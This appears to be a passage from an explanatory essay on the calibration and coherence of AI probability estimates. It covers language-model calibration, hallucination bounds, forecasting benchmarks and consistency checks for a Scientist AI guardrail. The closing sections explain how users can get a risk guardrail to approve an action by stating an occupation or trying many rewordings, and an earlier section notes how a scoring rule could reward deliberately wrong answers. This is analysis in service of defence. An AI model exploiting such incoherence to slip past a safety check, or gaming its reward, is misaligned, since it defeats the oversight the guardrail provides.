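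More than 650 experiments covered trivia, factual questions and mathematics, using models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, which were trained only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Their calibration differed little between one-word and full-sentence answers, and small models were as well calibrated as large ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation from the logarithmic score, which measures how well a base model predicts its training text. Suppose that on questions where the model is 70% confident, it is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every string that gives the favored answer by 0.64, then renormalizing, lowers the confidence to 60% and improves the average score by 0.023. Good training should already have made such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is perfectly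 calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind improves its score.

The proof doesn't depend on producing text one token at a time, so a similar argument applies to energy functions. Subtract a constant b from the energy of every world in which the answer is yes. Starting from b = 0, the average logarithmic score changes at the rate

d(score) / db = average stated probability of yes − frequency of yes

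Lower scores are better, so if the model states 70% and the frequency is 60%, making b slightly negative improves the score. Training can improve the score by changing b unless the stated probability equals the frequency. If the two are equal within every group of questions with the same stated probability, the model is calibrated.

This is harder for an energy-based model for two reasons. First, the score includes log Z, which many training methods avoid. With score matching on two well-separated clusters, for example, changing b barely affects the loss, so training can leave b at the wrong value. Second, the right b may differ between questions answered with 70% and questions answered with 90%, and the model has to tell these apart without running a sampler each time.

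A version of the second condition applies to language models. To adjust the first token correctly, a model must be able to predict, before writing anything, which answers it is likely to give. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models were better calibrated where the add-ons predicted well.

Reasoning step by step breaks this condition, because the model often can't predict its answer until it has worked through the problem. On mathematics questions, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was nearly always right, but its share of the responses was well below 100%. Further training can also worsen calibration. A base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both better calibrated than a version trained with direct preference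 optimization, which teaches a model to favor some answers over others and doesn't use a proper score.

These results concern questions whose correct answers are common in text. If most documents repeat the same mistake, a base model can predict those documents accurately and still be confidently wrong.

### Writing an answer and judging one

A system can be calibrated and still produce false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) connects the errors a model makes when it writes to its errors on the yes-or-no question "Is this output valid?"

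They imagine a test in which half the examples are valid outputs from the training distribution and half are random invalid ones. The model acts as a classifier by calling an output valid if its probability exceeds 1 divided by the number of possible invalid outputs. If the training data contain no errors, then

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − (valid outputs / invalid outputs) − δ

Here δ is a calibration error, the difference between the probability the model gives to the outputs it classifies as valid and the probability those outputs have in the data.

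A model that has no information about a person's birthday might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date and is wrong on the valid half of the examples. With a classification error of 50% and δ of zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. If the model picks a date at random, it is wrong with probability 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

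For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound from how often each fact appears in the training data. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but then its outputs no longer match the training distribution.

The first bound covers any model that fits a probability distribution to data, including energy-based models. For those, the cutoff on probability becomes a cutoff on energy, as in the detection task in LeCun's tutorial. If an energy function can't separate true statements from false ones, sampling from it will produce false ones, even if every training example was true. The bound provides a closer theoretical link to energy-based models than the experiments on language models do, but it sets a minimum error rate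 and doesn't establish calibration.

Answering yes-or-no questions with probabilities avoids the forced error. The model with no information can answer 1/365 when asked whether the person was born on July 3, or on any other date, and all 365 answers are calibrated. The factor of two disappears when each question has only one wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues show that the generation error is then at least the error of the best classifier the model family can provide.

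"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes hallucination partly to current tests. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only help the score. The paper suggests stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A system that is 80% sure would expect to lose a point by answering, so it should abstain. A proper score goes further because it rewards the right probability at every level of confidence.

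### Training with a proper score

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used a proper score to train a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer and states a confidence q. The reward is

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports q = p, the expected reward is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance.

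Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score would break this. For an answer with a 10% chance of being right, the expected reward would be 0.10 − 0.33 = −0.23, so the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%, which would earn zero. This happens because the model chooses which claim to make. The logarithmic score is safe to use when somebody else supplies the claim, as in a yes-or-no query.

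Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. They then tested the model on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | Average ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
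| The same, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward for correct answers plus Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets, the stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. The probabilities were also less informative than an ECE of 0.03 suggests. The model's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, compared with the 0.235 it would have scored by reporting 62.1% for every answer.

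A designer could train the last stage of an energy-based system in the same way, by scoring its final probabilities on questions with known answers. That would correct errors on similar questions, whatever caused those errors. The results on unfamiliar datasets suggest that the correction would be much less reliable on different kinds of questions.

### Forecasting tournaments in 2026

Questions about the future are a stricter test, because no training data can contain the answers. Questions that have already been resolved are a poor substitute. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, warns that search results can leak outcomes and that models can't ignore what they learned in training.

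ForecastBench scores AI systems on new questions and compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Half of a system's overall score comes from questions on prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and half from questions that a program generates from data series such as stock prices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the best language models trailed the superforecasters by 0.017 on the Brier score, after improving by 0.015 in a year.

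By the summer of 2026, AI systems had nearly closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

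The human side of the comparison is less certain. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty between their questions and newer ones. According to *The copier line*, their score is based on 57 market questions and 521 data questions, with the two groups weighted equally. On the 57 market questions, one 90% forecast that turns out wrong instead of right raises the average Brier score by 0.014. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, put their Brier score on market questions in spring 2026 at about 0.039, against 0.059 for the best AI. That 0.020 lead is not much larger than the effect of one such miss.

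Metaculus has AI forecasters and professionals forecast the same questions. In spring 2026, it compared the ten best of 173 AI forecasters with a team of ten professionals on 99 questions. On a scale where zero means equal performance, the AI team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In four earlier seasons, scores had ranged from −8.9 to −20.0. On the 63 yes-or-no questions alone, the spring score was −2.51. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26 over all types of question, and the difference was again far from statistically significant.

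These rankings combine calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, so a good rank doesn't prove good calibration. The Metaculus synthesis reports that a simple correction improved the Brier scores of AI forecasters from early 2025 by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The correction, known as Platt scaling, is

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

with a and b fitted to settled questions. It combines a temperature correction with a constant shift. If the corrected probabilities were right, an improvement of 0.016 means that the original ones were typically off by about 13 percentage points.

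The leading publicly described systems generate subquestions, search for news and combine forecasts from several language models. Their success shows that AI can give good probabilities for yes-or-no questions about the real world without summing over every possible world. It doesn't test how well energies can be converted into probabilities, and there is little direct evidence on that. OuYang and colleagues compared free energies with a reference value for one molecule, and the V-JEPA experiments compared prediction errors within pairs of videos. Neither checked stated probabilities against frequencies over a large set of questions.

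### Questions that never resolve

We can only score a forecast if somebody eventually learns the answer, which excludes many propositions about hidden causes. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) discusses whether an election result would harm the economy. We will only observe the economy after the result that actually happens. Even the simpler conditional question of how the economy will do if a certain party wins can't be scored if that party loses. About a year earlier, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

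The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study both kinds of question. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it many times to see how often each outcome follows. They could test an energy-based world model the same way, since the game supplies frequencies for questions that have no observable answer in real life. Good results in the game might not carry over to the real world.

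If a guardrail blocks every action with a stated risk above 5%, nobody learns how many of the blocked actions would have caused harm, so its record contains outcomes only for stated risks of 5% or less. Testing calibration above 5% requires letting some risky actions go ahead, preferably in a simulation.

### When the questions change

A system that is well calibrated on the test questions may still be poorly calibrated on those it receives later. The answer head that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia and the model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA both lost calibration on new datasets. Time has a similar effect. The Metaculus synthesis cites a benchmark on which language models' performance on true-or-false news questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged.

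Alexander points out that forecasters with excellent general records have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' famous Millennium Prize Problems that year. One surprise of this kind proves little, because one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen. Repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence of miscalibration about AI progress, which an average over all subjects can hide. Calibration on elections and stock prices is therefore weak evidence about a Scientist AI's forecasts of harm from new AI systems.

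### Rare events

Suppose a system gives a certain kind of action less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. The limit of about 3/n for an event that never appears in n sampled futures also applies to n independent real cases. So we need about 30,000 cases without a disaster to support the system's estimate with 95% confidence. If one disaster occurs, we need about 47,000 cases.

The choice of score matters here too, because a Brier score averaged over many safe actions can look excellent even if the system understates the risk a hundredfold. Suppose the true risk is 1% but the system always predicts 0.01%. Its average Brier score is only 1% worse than if it always predicted 1%, but its average logarithmic score is 65% worse, at 0.092 instead of 0.056.

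Testing a system on each step that leads to a disaster takes fewer cases than testing it on the whole disaster, just as splitting a rare event into stages reduces the number of samples needed to estimate its probability. With four steps that each have a 10% probability, about 900 cases of each are enough to estimate the product of the probabilities to within about 20%. For the later steps, the cases must be ones in which the earlier failures have already occurred. The result supports the system's answer about the whole disaster only if that answer equals the product of its answers about the steps.

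## Testing whether separate answers fit together

Suppose a forecasting system puts the chance that a storm hits a northern port at 60%, the chance that it hits a southern port at 70%, and the chance that it hits both at 20%. Each answer is normalized, because the system gives the matching "no" answers 40%, 30% and 80%. But no single probability distribution is consistent with all three. The chance of missing the northern port is 40% and the chance of missing the southern port is 30%, so the chance of missing at least one is at most 70%. The chance of hitting both must therefore be at least 30%.

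A set of probabilities is coherent if they could all come from one probability distribution. We can test coherence without knowing any outcomes, so the test also works for questions that never resolve. In any distribution, the chance of hitting at least one port is the sum of the chances of hitting each port, minus the chance of hitting both. This can't exceed 100%, but the system's answers give 110%. Whatever the true probabilities are, the errors in the three answers add up to at least 10 percentage points, so at least one answer is off by more than 3 points, though we can't tell which one from this test.

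### A guaranteed loss

Philosophers and statisticians have described incoherence in terms of bets since Frank Ramsey's work in 1926. Suppose the system will buy or sell contracts that pay 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, each at a price equal to the probability the system gives that event. A bettor sells the system a contract on the northern port for 0.60 and one on the southern port for 0.70, and buys a contract on both ports for 0.20. The system has paid 1.10 more than it received.

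| The storm hits | System collects | System pays out | System's final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ports | 2 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Only the northern port | 1 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Only the southern port | 1 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Neither port | 0 | 0 | −1.10 |

The system loses at least 0.10 in every case. A set of bets with a guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book, and one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. If the system had assigned a 30% chance to hitting both ports, the bettor's profit would have been zero in the first three cases.

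### One energy function or many separate answers

A system that computes every answer exactly from one energy function always gives coherent answers, because each answer is a share of the same total weight. Coherence is therefore no evidence that the energies are right. In the earlier model with eight worlds, the first variable is 1 with probability 20%, the second with probability 30%, both with probability 10%, and at least one with probability 40%. Doubling all the energies changes these probabilities to about 4%, 11%, 2% and 13%, which still fit together.

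Sampling preserves coherence if the system uses the same sampled worlds for every question. If it draws 740 new worlds for each question, its answers to "will it rain?" and "will it stay dry?" typically add up to about 97% or 103% when the true probability of each is 50%. Slow Markov chains can produce much larger errors. If the run for the first question never leaves the rainy worlds and the run for the second never leaves the dry ones, both answers are 100%.

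Correcting each answer's calibration separately can also break coherence. Suppose three candidates each have a one-in-three chance of winning an election. A temperature correction that halves the log-odds raises each probability to 41%, for a total of 124%. Changing the inverse temperature β of the energy function instead would keep the total at 100%.

The guarantee also depends on how the system decides which worlds count as yes. If a separate classifier labels video clips for each wording of a question, it may count a clip as showing "it rained" but not "rain fell". The two answers then differ even if the weights are exact.

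A network that answers each query directly does not derive its answers from a common set of worlds. Even if its training examples come from one coherent model, its errors can differ from question to question. Recovering the partition function Z from such answers could therefore give different values depending on the order of the questions. Bengio and colleagues accept that in practice their Predictor will "never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution".

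They expect training to reduce the problem. The Bayesian posterior is a single distribution, so any incoherent set of answers must differ from it somewhere, and that difference keeps the training objective J above zero. If all three port answers were within one percentage point of the posterior, the chance of hitting both could fall below its lower limit by at most 3 points. But as with other errors, a low J allows large contradictions on rare queries.

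### Richardson's measure of inconsistency

Bengio and colleagues also describe training as the removal of inconsistencies, citing work by their coauthor Oliver Richardson, but they don't commit to a particular formula. Richardson's work uses probabilistic dependency graphs, which, unlike Bayesian networks, can represent conflicting statements about probabilities. *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2020) argues that keeping a conflict visible can be useful. For instance, if two sources disagree because they define "gun" differently, looking up the law may be better than merging their figures.

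The measure looks for the distribution μ that comes closest to all the stated probabilities. If μ gives a proposition probability m and the system gives it q, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

D(m, q) = m log(m/q) + (1 − m) log((1 − m)/(1 − q))

This divergence is zero if m equals q and positive otherwise. The inconsistency is the smallest total divergence over all choices of μ, with each answer's divergence multiplied by the confidence placed in that answer. For the two ports, with a confidence of 1 in each answer, the best μ has probabilities of about 56%, 67% and 23%, and the inconsistency is 0.008.

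Which answers the repair changes depends on the confidence assigned to each. If we trust the 20% completely, the best repair keeps it and lowers the other two to 55% and 65%. The repair may therefore change a correct answer to fit a wrong one. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) instead uses an older measure, based on the smallest changes to the stated probabilities that restore consistency. For the ports, a total change of 10 percentage points is enough.

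Answers that agree with each other can still contradict the data, so a training objective has to include the data among the statements it compares. One measure of inconsistency can then penalize both contradictions between answers and disagreement with observations. If a network gives rain a probability of 70% and a fully trusted record shows that it rained, the inconsistency is −log 0.7, or about 0.36, which is the logarithmic score. *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph* (2022) extends this idea to many standard training losses.

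For a conditional answer, the formula multiplies the divergence by the probability that μ assigns to the context. If two answers about a new kind of attack flatly contradict each other, but μ assigns such an attack a probability of 1 in 10,000, the contradiction adds almost nothing to the total. An objective based on this measure would need extra weight on such contexts, much as J reserves a minimum share of its weight for queries about harm.

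### Why nobody can check every answer

Deciding whether a list of probabilities is coherent is called probabilistic satisfiability. With 100 basic statements, there are about 10^30 possible combinations of true and false, and the list is coherent if some probability distribution over those combinations matches it. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that the problem is NP-complete.

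Checking whether a list of probabilities is coherent is NP-hard because it includes the earlier problem of the switches. If every rule about the switches has a probability of 100%, the list is coherent only if some setting satisfies all the rules. The problem is also in NP because every coherent list has a short proof. For m stated probabilities, some matching distribution uses at most m + 1 worlds, and we can verify the match by adding up those worlds' probabilities.

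Measuring the degree of inconsistency is also hard. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) shows that approximating a version of Richardson's measure is #P-hard, although the proof applies only when the error must be exponentially small. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* (Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues, 2026) proposes working on a small part of the graph at a time. Its algorithm selects some statements and some parameters, then adjusts those parameters to reduce the inconsistency among those statements. This gives a tractable underestimate of the total inconsistency, but fixing one conflict can create others elsewhere.

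In practice, researchers check small groups of related questions. Four common checks are:

- **Negation:** the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 100%.
- **Paraphrase:** two wordings of the same proposition get the same probability.
- **Conjunction:** the probability of "A and B" is at least the sum of the two separate probabilities minus 100%, and at most the smaller of them.
- **Conditioning:** the probability of A, times the probability of B given A, equals the probability of "A and B".

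A failed check proves that the answers are incoherent, but incoherent answers can still pass all the small checks. Suppose three candidates compete for one seat, and a system gives each a 50% chance of winning and any two a 0% chance of both winning. Every pair passes the conjunction check, but the three chances of winning add up to 150%.

### Do inconsistent forecasters make worse forecasts?

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested whether language models that contradict themselves more also make less accurate forecasts. A language model turned 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 questions based on news articles into groups of related questions, such as a question and its negation. Eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, then answered each question separately. Most answered 500 groups for each of ten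 consistency checks.

The researchers scored each group of answers by the largest gain a bettor could guarantee by replacing the stated probabilities with better ones, where the gain is the improvement in the total logarithmic score. By the minimax theorem, this guaranteed gain equals Richardson's inconsistency when every answer is given equal confidence. Replacing the port answers with 56%, 67% and 23% therefore improves the total logarithmic score by at least about 0.008, whatever the outcome.

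A group failed if its score was at least 0.01, which is the score for assigning probabilities of 50% and 60% to two opposite outcomes. The port answers would narrowly pass. The table below gives failure rates for OpenAI's o1-mini, which was one of the best reasoning models at the time, and the correlation across forecasters between inconsistency and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

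| Check | o1-mini failures, platform questions | o1-mini failures, news questions | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conjunction | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditioning | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | – | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Overall, inconsistency predicted inaccuracy, but how well depended heavily on the check. Conditioning was the best single predictor on platform questions and among the best on news questions. Negation was useful on platform questions, but on news questions the forecasters who were more consistent under negation were slightly less accurate. A simple check can mislead partly because a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes both the negation and paraphrase checks. That forecaster fails the conditioning check, because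 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

Paleka and colleagues also used a measure designed for forecasters that sample from a world model. It counts how many standard deviations the answers are from those such a forecaster would give. The overall correlations were higher on this measure, at 0.85 for platform questions and 0.66 for news questions.

Some of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions. The number of forecasters was small, and all the models date from 2024.

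Making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks GPT-4o mini a question and some related ones, replaces the answers with the nearest coherent set, and returns the new answer to the original question. The program became more consistent on the checks it used to adjust the answers, but not reliably on others. Its accuracy can fail to improve despite the guaranteed improvement in the logarithmic score, because the guarantee covers the total for all the answers in a group, and the one answer the program returns can get worse.

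The program can also leave contradictions. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 60% and 70% to three wordings of the same question. Reconciling the first two gives about 55%, and reconciling the last two gives about 65%, so the repaired answers still disagree.

### Separate conversations

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) ran a smaller test on newer models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. They used 30 scenarios, ten for each of the negation, paraphrase and threshold checks. In the threshold scenarios, a model must not rate passing a higher threshold as more likely than passing a lower one. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers contradicted each other in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and check.

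Some contradictions were large. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and 88% that it would not. It gave a 3% probability of "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but 10% that the death toll would "reach four figures".

The overall rate makes the models look worse than these examples do, because Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a violation, even one of a single percentage point. They also sampled the answers with some randomness, so repeating the same question could produce a different number.

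When the researchers asked the related questions in one conversation, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. The model's input then included its earlier answers, so it could pass the negation check by subtracting its first answer from 100%, however inaccurate that answer was. The researchers didn't test whether the incoherent forecasts were less accurate.

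Another experiment in the same study does connect incoherence with performance. Language models played Twenty Questions, guessing 40 different animals. The researchers compared each model's probabilities for the possible animals with those obtained by applying Bayes' rule to the model's own judgments about single questions, such as whether a penguin swims. Without step-by-step reasoning, the two sets of probabilities soon diverged. A program that applied Bayes' rule to those judgments finally gave the correct animal a probability at least 30 percentage points higher on average than the models did. Some of this advantage may come from better questions, because the program also chose what to ask. Reasoning made the gap much smaller.

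### When each answer stands alone

A guardrail that asks for one probability, compares it with a threshold and then discards it may not need coherence. Suppose the true probability of an event is 60%. A system that gives the event 61% and its negation 41% is incoherent, while one that gives 30% and 70% is coherent. The incoherent system is usually more useful for a decision that depends on only one of the two answers, because both of its answers are much closer to the true probabilities. Enforcing consistency also failed to improve accuracy, which supports the same conclusion.

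But even a single answer depends on its context. Suppose a guardrail blocks actions with a risk of 5% or more. It estimates the risk of a request at 8% when the user's occupation is unknown, 3% when the user is a chemist, and 3% when the user is not a chemist. These answers are incoherent, because the first must be an average of the other two. Users could get the request approved by stating any occupation.

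The Scientist AI's guardrail also directly compares the Predictor's answers for the risk if it releases a prediction and the risk if it withholds it. Suppose the release makes no difference and the true risk is 1% either way. If the Predictor answers 1.2% for releasing and 0.8% for withholding, each answer is close to the truth, but the log-odds appear to rise by 0.41. With a low enough threshold, the guardrail would block a harmless prediction. Errors in the opposite direction could hide a real increase in risk.

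Chained explanations combine many answers. If a harmful outcome requires ten steps, each with a probability of 95% given the steps before it, the probability of the whole chain is 60%. If the Predictor puts each step at 90%, the result is 35%, and asking it about the outcome directly may give a third figure. Bengio and colleagues expect training to make use of such disagreements. They argue that an explanation that looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion must violate the consistency constraints between its statements, and the objective penalizes those violations. Fornasiere and colleagues add that explanations use the same words in many contexts, which helps keep the meaning of each statement fixed. But the penalty can work only if training covers the relevant combinations of statements.

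People can easily exploit inconsistent answers by rephrasing the question. Suppose an action has a true risk of 10%, and each new wording shifts the estimated log-odds by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A guardrail that approves actions with an estimated risk below 5% would approve this one for about 7% of wordings. Someone who tries 20 wordings has a 75% chance of at least one approval.

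Bengio and colleagues propose testing the Predictor with paraphrases, translations, contradictions and implications. A guardrail could also use paraphrases at run time. If it rewrote each question five ways and averaged the log-odds of the answers, the chance of approving the action would fall to about 0.04% per attempt, and the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds would be less than 1%. This works only if the errors differ between wordings. If the network represents the action itself incorrectly, all five answers may agree and be wrong.
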